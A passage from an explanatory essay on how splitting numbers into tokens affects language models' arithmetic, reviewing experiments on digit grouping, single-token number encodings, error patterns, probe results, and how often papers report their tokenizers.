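Changing the tokenizer can also change the number of parameters, because a model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. If each vector has 2,048 numbers, Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens takes about 160 million more parameters than GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. A Llama-style layer of this width has about 50 million parameters, so the model with Llama 3's tokenizer would need about three fewer layers to keep the total equal.

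Hugging Face made this trade and gave models with larger vocabularies fewer layers. A model with fewer layers performs fewer steps of computation in each forward pass, which could hurt its arithmetic regardless of how its tokenizer splits numbers. For their fourteen TokSuite models, Altıntaş and colleagues instead kept the layers the same and let the total number of parameters vary.

Meister avoided the choice by building 44 new tokenizers with about 128,000 tokens each and training 1.27-billion-parameter models with them. But these tokenizers also differed in the algorithm that chose their vocabularies. The five built with UnigramLM, an alternative to BPE, had no multi-digit tokens, whatever rule Meister set for grouping digits. Comparing them with the tokenizers that group digits therefore also meant comparing UnigramLM with BPE. Models whose token boundaries matched the commas better tended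 to do worse on a test of English grammar, which Meister attributes to the algorithm and not to the digits.

The amount of training is even harder to equalise. Consider sums of two six-digit numbers with a six-digit answer, such as 231234 + 124514 = 355748, counting the plus and equals signs as one token each.

| | Chunks of three | Single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per sum | 8 | 20 |
| Sums in a budget of 1,000 tokens | 125 | 50 |
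| Tokens needed for 125 sums | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Forward passes per answer | 2 | 6 |

If both models train on the same number of tokens, the single-digit model sees 40% as many sums. If they train on the same text, it processes 2.5 times as many tokens, which takes roughly 2.5 times the computation. In both cases, it has three times as many forward passes in which to work out each answer.

The differences are smaller but still present in ordinary text, where most tokens aren't numbers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens in five languages, which covered 264 gigabytes of text with GPT-2's tokenizer and 452 with Llama 3's. Most of this gap must come from the other four languages, because GPT-2's tokenizer uses 1.30 tokens per English word and Llama 3's uses 1.26.

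Altıntaş and colleagues trained the models on equal numbers of tokens because training length strongly affects performance, and equal amounts of text would have left some models relatively undertrained or overtrained. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text. The models' robustness to typos and unusual formatting followed the same pattern as before, though the amount of text affected their accuracy on unaltered questions. TokSuite's benchmark has only 20 basic maths questions, not counting altered versions, and they were chosen so that most of the models could answer them, so it provides little evidence about arithmetic errors.

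Existing tokenizers also differ in many ways at once, including their handling of spaces, accents and contractions. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), which includes tests of the TokSuite models, reaches the conclusion in its title.

*You Only Train Once* (2025) describes training one model on numbers split in many ways, instead of a separate model for each tokenizer, and gradually adjusting how often each split occurs. This saves a lot of computation and makes the model familiar with several splits. But all the splits share one set of weights, so we can't use the method to find out what a model would have learned from one split alone.

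### Base 10 against base 1000

An earlier study, *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), matched the training examples instead of the tokens. It trained the open Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to add or multiply numbers of up to ten digits, using training sets of 8,192 to 524,288 problems. It wrote the same numbers in base 10, 100 or 1000, which amounts to grouping digits from the right into tokens of one, two or three. Some models started from random weights and others from Pythia's pretrained weights.

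Models that started from random weights needed the least data to reach a given performance when they used base 10, at every model size and for both addition and multiplication. Boundary mismatches can't explain this advantage, because R2L groups don't produce them. Among models that started from pretrained weights, the bases performed about equally well on addition, but base 10 still did better on multiplication.

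Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each token occurs in training. A rough count, not from their paper, shows how large this effect could be. Base 10 has only 100 possible pairs of digits to add. With number lengths spread evenly from one to ten digits, two numbers overlap in 3.85 columns on average, so even the smallest training set contains each pair about 300 times. Base 1000 has a million possible pairs, and two numbers overlap in only about 1.7 columns on average, so even the largest training set has about 870,000 column additions, fewer than one per pair.

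A base-1000 model could therefore do worse simply because it was trained on fewer examples of each pair of tokens. It might still be learning the same method as the base-10 model, adding matching tokens and carrying.

Hugging Face and Zhou and colleagues both found that single-digit tokens worked best for models trained from scratch, although they matched their models' training differently. Hugging Face's single-digit model was probably trained on fewer numbers than the models it was compared with, while Zhou and colleagues' single-digit (base-10) models were trained on the same numbers as the others but on more tokens. Because the two results agree, it is unlikely that either choice of training budget produced them by itself. In both experiments, however, the single-digit models used more forward passes per answer and were trained on each number token more often.

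In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues compare two maths models on multiplication and report that the single-digit model did consistently better. Their figures support this for word problems but not for all direct multiplication. When multiplying two three-digit numbers directly, the single-digit model got 30.7% right and the multi-digit model got 79.0%.

### Errors that drop a whole token

Zhou and colleagues also examined wrong answers, which few of these comparisons do. They gave the models numbers longer than any in training, and the models that had started from pretrained weights often ignored the end of the longer number.

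| Base | Problem | Correct answer | Model's answer | Digits ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83186863480 + 3 | 83186863483 | 8318686351 | 1 |
| 100 | 73476644303 + 3 | 73476644306 | 734766446 | 2 |
| 1000 | 2929747175022 + 9 | 2929747175031 | 2929747184 | 3 |

All three models made the same mistake. They dropped the last token and added the small number to what was left. The errors look different in digits because the tokenizer determined how many digits were lost. All three models came from pretrained Pythia models, though, so they may have inherited the error. Models that started from random weights hardly ever made it. One of them, in base 10, answered 26350789807 + 1 with 2635079091, apparently adding the 1 in several places.

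The limit on length also depended on the number of tokens. In base 1000, an 11-digit number takes four tokens, the same as a ten-digit number, and a base-1000 model got about 90% of sums right when the first number had 11 digits and the second had one to eight. Its accuracy quickly fell to zero once a number needed a fifth token. In base 10, an 11-digit number has one more token than any number in training. A researcher who looked only at digits might conclude that one model had learned a more general method of addition than the other, when both failed on numbers with more tokens than any in training.

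The models may really differ in how they handle carries. For 39682995318 + 2, a base-10 model answered 3968299534. It dropped the final 8, added 2 to the remaining number to get 3968299533, and then added 1, as if carrying from 8 + 2. In similar examples, the base-100 and base-1000 models also dropped the last token but didn't carry from it. All of these answers are wrong, so an accuracy score would treat them alike. Zhou and colleagues chose the examples by hand and don't report how often each kind of error occurred, so this difference is better treated as a hypothesis than as a measured result.

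### One token for a whole number

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, compared ordinary tokens with three methods that give every number a single token, whatever its length. They trained models of 117 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens of text and number problems.

The three methods differ in how they turn a number into a vector. xVal rescales the number to a small range and multiplies one fixed vector by the result. FoNE places the number on a series of circles, much like those researchers found inside GPT-J. BitTokens, Kreitner and colleagues' own method, uses the 64 bits in which a computer stores the number. The table gives each model's share of exactly correct answers when it learned all the tasks together.

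| Operation | Chunks of up to three | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.2% | 76.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 3.0% | 16.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% | 98.2% |

Kreitner and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for FoNE's low score on multiplication. To add two numbers on a circle, a model only has to add their angles. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so the model must recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back. FoNE did much better on addition than on multiplication, as this argument predicts. An accuracy gap that follows from an argument about the encoding is better evidence than one that researchers explain only afterwards, but it still doesn't show which steps the model carried out.

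Models with different tokenizers also received different training examples, because each model's results affected what it was trained on next. The training program gave each model more practice on the tasks it was worst at, and introduced harder problems as the model improved.

Increasing the difficulty gradually had a large effect on multiplication. Kreitner and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, roughly the share of 15 significant digits that a model gets right before its first error. With the gradual increase, this score was 0.450 for chunks, 0.893 for single digits and 0.991 for BitTokens. Without it, the scores were 0.339, 0.484 and 0.385, which put single digits ahead of BitTokens. The ranking therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on how they represent numbers.

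Training on each task separately also changed the gaps. On addition and subtraction alone, the model with chunked tokens scored 0.999 and the one with single-digit tokens scored 1.000. On finding the mean of several numbers, they scored 0.976 and 0.965, far above the BitTokens model at 0.534. Kreitner and colleagues think ordinary tokens help here because the model writes the answer over several forward passes and can work it out in stages.

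*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports less favourable results for alternatives to standard BPE. It compares BPE with special number encodings, models that read raw bytes, and distillation, in which a model with a new way of chunking digits is trained to imitate a model with another tokenizer. None of the three gave a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than BPE.

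This needn't contradict Hugging Face's result, since a tokenizer can improve arithmetic and make something else worse. It fits less well with Kreitner and colleagues' finding that BitTokens did not harm language ability. In their joint training, the BitTokens model predicted web text best. But the training program may have helped it, because a model that masters arithmetic quickly has more of its training budget left for text. When the models trained on text alone, the differences were much smaller.

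### Why accuracy is not enough

Of the experiments here that compare ways of splitting numbers, only the one by Zhou and colleagues describes patterns in the wrong answers. Hugging Face reports accuracy, and Kreitner and colleagues also measure how close each answer was to the correct one.

A gap in accuracy doesn't show that two models learned different procedures. Imagine two models that both add column by column and make independent mistakes. If one gets each digit right 67.5% of the time and the other 55%, their accuracy on five-digit answers will be

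0.675⁵ ≈ 0.14 and 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

These are the scores of Hugging Face's single-digit and R2L models at five digits, though the real test also included other operations. Both models could be using the same procedure, with the whole gap arising because one carries it out less reliably. Equal scores wouldn't show that the models share a procedure either, since two models can fail equally often on different sums.

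Scores near zero are especially uninformative. GPT-3.5's trouble with longer answers stood out because it got most other sums right. A model that gets 3% of all problems right offers no such contrast, and its few successes may be unusually easy problems. Exact accuracy on multiplication was so low that Zhou and colleagues relied on partial-credit measures. One counts how many digits must change to make the model's answer correct. Although this count can rank two poor models, it doesn't distinguish a misplaced carry from a lucky guess at a few digits.

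The wrong answers may still be informative, as the dropped tokens show. A better comparison would save every answer and test the models at points in training when they are equally accurate, say at 90% on addition. If the single-digit model then failed mainly on cascading carries and the three-digit model mainly at token boundaries, the difference could not be explained by one model being further along in learning addition.

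Even in this comparison, the models would use different numbers of forward passes. In the experiments by Hugging Face and by Zhou and colleagues, each model split numbers the same way in the question and the answer. Their results therefore can't show whether single digits help by making numbers easier to read or by giving the model more steps to write the answer.

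## Separating the split of the input from the split of the answer

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models that could receive numbers in one form and answer in another, to separate the effect of the question's tokens from that of the answer's.

### Why the answer's tokens matter

A model that answers 347 + 231 with the single token 578 has one forward pass to produce all three digits, instead of the three it would have if it wrote one digit per token.

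The answer's tokens also determine what training rewards. For each output token, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For an answer in one token, the loss is

L = −ln p(578).

For an answer in digits, written from the units upwards, it is

L = −ln p(8) − ln p(7 | 8) − ln p(5 | 8, 7),

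where p(7 | 8) is the probability of 7 after the model has seen the 8.

Random guessing gives the same total loss whether a three-digit answer is one token or three, since ln 1000 = 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.91. But Baeumel and colleagues argue that the single token is much harder to learn, because its loss gives no partial credit for correct digits and does not show which digit was wrong.

A model that writes whole-number answers as single tokens can also get partial credit. Suppose the correct answer is 578, and the model has learned only that it ends in 8, so it spreads its probability evenly over the 100 numbers that do. Then p(578) = 1/100 and the loss falls to 4.61, the same as for a model that writes the 8 correctly and guesses the other two digits. But nothing marks those 100 tokens as alike, so the whole-number model has to learn from examples which answers share a last digit, whereas a model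 that writes digits has a single token for 8.

### Four kinds of model

Each model had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and learned only to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. All the models shared a vocabulary containing every number from 0 to 999. The experimenters split a number into digits by writing it with only the tokens 0 to 9. They could therefore change the form of the question or the answer without changing the network.

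The main experiment used numbers written backwards, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875 and the models never had to predict a carry. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that writing the units first makes addition much easier to learn. In that paper, models that wrote three-digit sums in the normal order stayed just above 85% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, while models that wrote the answer backwards went from failure to perfect addition between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

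The table shows each kind of model's average accuracy on 500 sums kept out of training. Each average covers the best saved versions of that kind of model, five for backwards numbers and four for the normal order.

| Question | Answer | 347 + 231 = 578, written backwards | Accuracy, backwards | Accuracy, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 7, 4, 3, +, 1, 3, 2, = then 8, 7, 5 | 100% | 100% |
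| Whole numbers | Digits | 743, +, 132, = then 8, 7, 5 | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 7, 4, 3, +, 1, 3, 2, = then 875 | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 743, +, 132, = then 875 | 85.3% | 89.9% |

Baeumel and colleagues trained 720 models for the backwards task, with ten random starting points for each combination of settings. They plotted accuracy during training only for models with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0001. Models with both question and answer in digits learned quickly from every starting point, while models with both in whole numbers learned unreliably and ended with lower accuracy. Each of the two mixed kinds had curves like those of the unmixed kind with the same form of answer. The researchers conclude that performance depends on the answer's tokens and is "largely invariant to input tokenization".

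### How much the question still matters

The best versions do not support such a strong conclusion. Among models that wrote the answer as a whole number, those that read the question digit by digit got 1.1% of sums wrong, and those that read whole numbers got 14.7% wrong.

Splitting the numbers in the question into digits raised accuracy by 13.6 percentage points when the answer was left whole and by 1.4 when the answer was split too, an average of 7.5. Splitting the answer raised it by 13.3 points when the question was left whole and by 1.1 when the question was split too, an average of 7.2. The two splits therefore helped about equally on average, and only models with neither split did badly.

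The learning rate may explain why the curves give a different impression. The five best models with digit questions and whole-number answers all used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate in the plotted curves, so the curves show this kind of model at a setting that did not suit it. The table has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out failed runs. A fairer comparison would use the best learning rate for each kind of model and count all ten runs.

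Repeating the experiment in normal digit order gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance. For models that use whole-number tokens in both the question and the answer, writing the digits backwards only renames the tokens, so the two tasks are equally hard, but their averages differed by 4.6 points. The 5.8-point effect of the question's tokenization on whole-number answers in normal order is therefore uncertain, but the 13.6-point effect in the main experiment is hard to attribute to chance.

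The question's tokens also affected which digits were wrong. In the main experiment, models that used a single token for each number in both the question and the answer got the units digit wrong in 14.3% of sums, the tens in 7.8% and the hundreds in 3.6%. Since 14.7% of their answers were wrong, at least 97% of the wrong answers had the wrong units digit. When the question was split into digits but the answer was still a single token, the units were wrong in only 0.2% of sums and the tens in 0.7%. These last figures come from fewer than 30 wrong answers, but the errors are clearly not concentrated in the units.

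Errors in the units digit are consistent with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that small models learn the highest digit first. Llama 3 also reads and writes these numbers as single tokens, but its errors are usually multiples of 10 or 100, which leave the units digit correct. Single-token numbers therefore do not lead to one characteristic error. Llama 3's training on longer numbers may explain the difference.

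The form of the input also mattered in an earlier experiment outside arithmetic. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on an artificial language with three characters. Giving a model groups of three characters as input helped at every model size. Making it predict groups of three helped a model with 85 million parameters but hurt one with 2.4 million. The addition models are close in size to the smaller model, so whole-number answers may cause less trouble in large models.

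Size alone may not be enough, though. In *Convergent Evolution*, one of the 300-million-parameter models with single-token sums never learned all the sums in its training set.

### Which digits the probes could read

Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the equals sign to see what the models had computed before answering. They used 5,000 sums and trained a separate probe for each digit of the answer at each layer.

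In models that wrote their answers one digit at a time, starting with the units, the probes could read the units digit, which the model was about to write, but their accuracy for the tens and hundreds stayed near chance. In models that wrote their answers as whole numbers, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer, although they read the units less well when the question was also in whole numbers. The overall pattern depended on the form of the answer, whichever form the question took.

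The paper explains this with a "minimal computation hypothesis", under which a model computes what the current output token requires and training does not directly reward it for computing more. The digit-writing models are the better evidence for this, because they have access to the whole question at the equals sign and could have computed the full answer there. A model that writes 578 as one token has to determine all three digits by the last layer, so it would be surprising if a probe found none of them.

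Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that a failed probe does not show that the information is missing. Their circular probes could not read the digits in models that used whole numbers in both the question and the answer, even though those models got most sums right. Using a more powerful probe with a layer of 64 hidden units, they found some trace of the later digits in the middle layers of models that turned whole-number questions into digit answers, but not in the last layer. They suspect that this probe was doing part of the addition itself.

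The large models in the earlier sections show a similar difference. Baeumel and colleagues found a group of neurons for each digit in Llama 3 but mainly one group in Gemma 2, which writes numbers one digit at a time. These models split numbers differently in both the question and the answer, so only the small models can separate the two effects.

### When the answer starts with the hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in the normal order, in which a model has to predict the carry into the hundreds. They expected some information about later digits to appear in the models that answer one digit at a time, because the first digit now depends on it.

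The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes in the last layer. Chance is 10%.

| Question | Digit of the answer | Backwards | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Second to be written | 11% | 29% |
| Digits | Third to be written | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second to be written | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third to be written | 18% | 56% |

The later digits did become easier to read, the adjacent digit more so than the last one. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) gives two possible reasons for such a result. Under its "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, a model computes something for the current token that also happens to be useful later. Under "pre-caching", it computes something now that only later tokens need. Baeumel and colleagues favour breadcrumbs, because the model needs information about the carry to write the first digit.

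A rough count supports this for models that read digits. To write the hundreds digit, a model has to determine whether the tens digits of the question sum to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9. Of the 100 possible pairs, these groups contain 45, 10 and 45.

- If the tens sum to less than 9, the best guess at the tens digit of the answer is 8, which is right for 9 pairs.
- If they sum to exactly 9, the model also has to know whether the units carry, and this determines the tens digit for all 10 pairs.
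- If they sum to more than 9, the best guess is 0, which is right for 9 pairs.

A probe that could read only this much would therefore be right about 28% of the time, almost exactly the 29% in the table. (The count ignores carries from the units in the two larger groups, which change it only slightly.)

The same explanation does not work for models that read whole numbers. Probes of these models found the tens digit 69% of the time and the units digit 56% of the time, far more than the carry requires. The probed models of both kinds got all 500 test sums right and wrote their answers in the same form, so the difference must be related to how they read the question. Perhaps a model that receives 347 as one token tends to combine the whole numbers before it extracts the hundreds digit. With digits in the usual order, the form of the question strongly affected what these models represented internally.

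These models also add to the evidence on limited lookahead. A model that ignored the units would get the first digit right only about 95% of the time, but the small models that used digits throughout scored 100%. Mistral and Gemma 2 seem to partly ignore the units, but this result shows that writing single digits does not force a model to do so.

Although these models add perfectly, the probes found the units digit of the answer only 13% of the time. The similarly low scores in Mistral and Gemma are therefore weak evidence that those models ignore the units digit.

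### What training rewards

According to Baeumel and colleagues, training does not reward a model that answers one digit at a time for working out later digits early. This is true of the loss on the current token, but later losses can also affect earlier computation. When the model writes the tens digit, it can use activations from the equals sign, so the loss on the tens digit can shape what the model learns to compute there.

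In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe two routes for these indirect effects. A later token can use information from an earlier position, which is called pre-caching, or training at one position can change weights that the network uses at every position. In one of their artificial tasks, two-layer models could not learn the solution when the researchers blocked the training signal from later tokens to earlier positions.

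So training can reward early work on later digits, even though the backwards models apparently did little of it. This work was mostly unnecessary for them because each later pass could work out its own digit. Blocking the same signal in the normal-order models would help explain the extra information in those that read whole numbers. If the later digits became hard to read, the models had probably been preparing them for later passes; otherwise, the digits were probably a by-product of finding the first one.

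The two-by-two design also does not show why answers split into digits are easier to learn. Splitting the answer gives each digit its own loss, but it also gives the model more forward passes and lets it use the digits it has already written. Baeumel and colleagues call the combined effect "output supervision", though only the separate losses are strictly supervision.

Seeing earlier digits doesn't always help in training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) compared ways of training a model on three-digit addition. In standard training, the model sees the correct earlier digits of an answer when it predicts the next one, which can give it a shortcut. For instance, if the sum of two single-digit numbers begins with 1, the next digit is more likely to be small, and a model can use this without adding anything. "Teacherless" training, which withholds the correct earlier digits, needed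 fewer examples than standard training with the answer in normal order, but slightly more than training with the answer reversed.

Another kind of output could separate the effect of a loss for each digit from the effect of a forward pass for each digit. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes how FoNE, the encoding that places numbers on circles, decodes each digit of an answer individually from the model's final activations, while the whole number remains one token and takes one pass. An experimenter could give the small addition models this kind of output and a separate loss for each digit. If they learned about as well as the models that write digits one by one, the separate losses would be the main advantage of writing digits that way. If they still struggled, the extra passes or the visible earlier digits would be more likely to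 explain that advantage.

### Why GPT-3.5 also needed a different question

The results for GPT-3.5 seem to conflict with the claim that the answer's tokens matter most. When Singh and Strouse changed only the grouping of the answer, accuracy improved much less than when the model also saw the question in R2L groups.

Baeumel and colleagues changed the tokens before training, whereas the GPT-3.5 experiment changed them afterwards. They trained a new model for each combination of input split and answer split, so each model was trained on the combination it had to handle. A new answer format could not change GPT-3.5's weights, so it could help only if the model's existing way of adding worked with that format.

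One small model, trained with digit questions and whole-number answers, reached 98.9%, although the tokens of its questions never matched those of its answers. But a finished model that had always answered in digits would almost certainly fail if it were required to write 875 as one token, because that token had never been a correct output in its training. Its failure would be no evidence of how well a model could learn to write whole-number answers.

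So the answer's tokens can strongly influence what a model learns, and the question's tokens limit how well the trained model can use what it has learned. For example, Zheng and colleagues nearly doubled Llama 3.1's accuracy on ten-digit problems by regrouping the digits of the question, without changing the model's weights.

The experiments also compared different kinds of split. The small models used only numbers up to 999, which L2R and R2L chunking split identically, so their results don't measure the effect of boundary mismatches. An experimenter could connect the two findings by training models on seven-digit sums, with L2R or R2L groups chosen separately for the question and the answer, and then regrouping the question after training to see which models fail. This would measure how tokenization affects learning and then how it affects a trained model.

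Baeumel and colleagues expect the answer's tokens to matter at any scale, since training always computes the loss on output tokens, but say they can't predict how large the effect would be in practice. Their experiment covers only three-digit addition in small models, and large language models use one tokenizer for question and answer. Later stages of training may also reward a complete solution rather than each token, and a model that writes out its working can spread the computation over many more forward passes.

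### How often papers report the tokenizer

If models with different tokenizers have learned different tasks, a difference in their scores may not reflect a difference in mathematical ability. To find out how often researchers consider this, Baeumel and colleagues searched ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL for papers with "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic" in the title. They removed papers that did not test numerical reasoning and checked every use of "token" in the remaining 120.

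| How the paper treated number tokenization | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentioned it | 11 |
| Compared single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning it | 83 |
| Tested only one of these types, without mentioning it | 20 |
| Did not mention it, and used a model with an undisclosed tokenizer | 6 |

Of the 11 papers that mentioned number tokenization, only three compared models with different schemes and discussed what the difference meant for the comparison. Four limited their tests to one scheme, two trained their own models, and two mentioned tokenization only as background. None noted that the tokenizer also determines what a model has to produce in each forward pass.

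The figure of 83 probably misses some mixed comparisons, because the survey used only two categories. It put GPT-J and Pythia, which split numbers irregularly, in the same multi-digit category as Llama 3, which uses regular three-digit chunks. A paper that compared Pythia with Llama 3 would count as testing one type, even though the two models often split the same number differently.

Comparing models from the same family does not avoid the problem either. The survey lists Phi-3 and DeepSeek-Math as single-digit, but Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as multi-digit. An improvement from one version to the next may come partly from the change of tokenizer.

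The survey does not show that tokenization distorted the results of any particular paper. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect of tokenization could be anywhere from negligible to decisive. They also say their title search and manual checks may contain errors. They recommend that papers report how each model tokenizes numbers, as they already do for its size and training data, and that researchers compare models with the same type of output tokens where possible.
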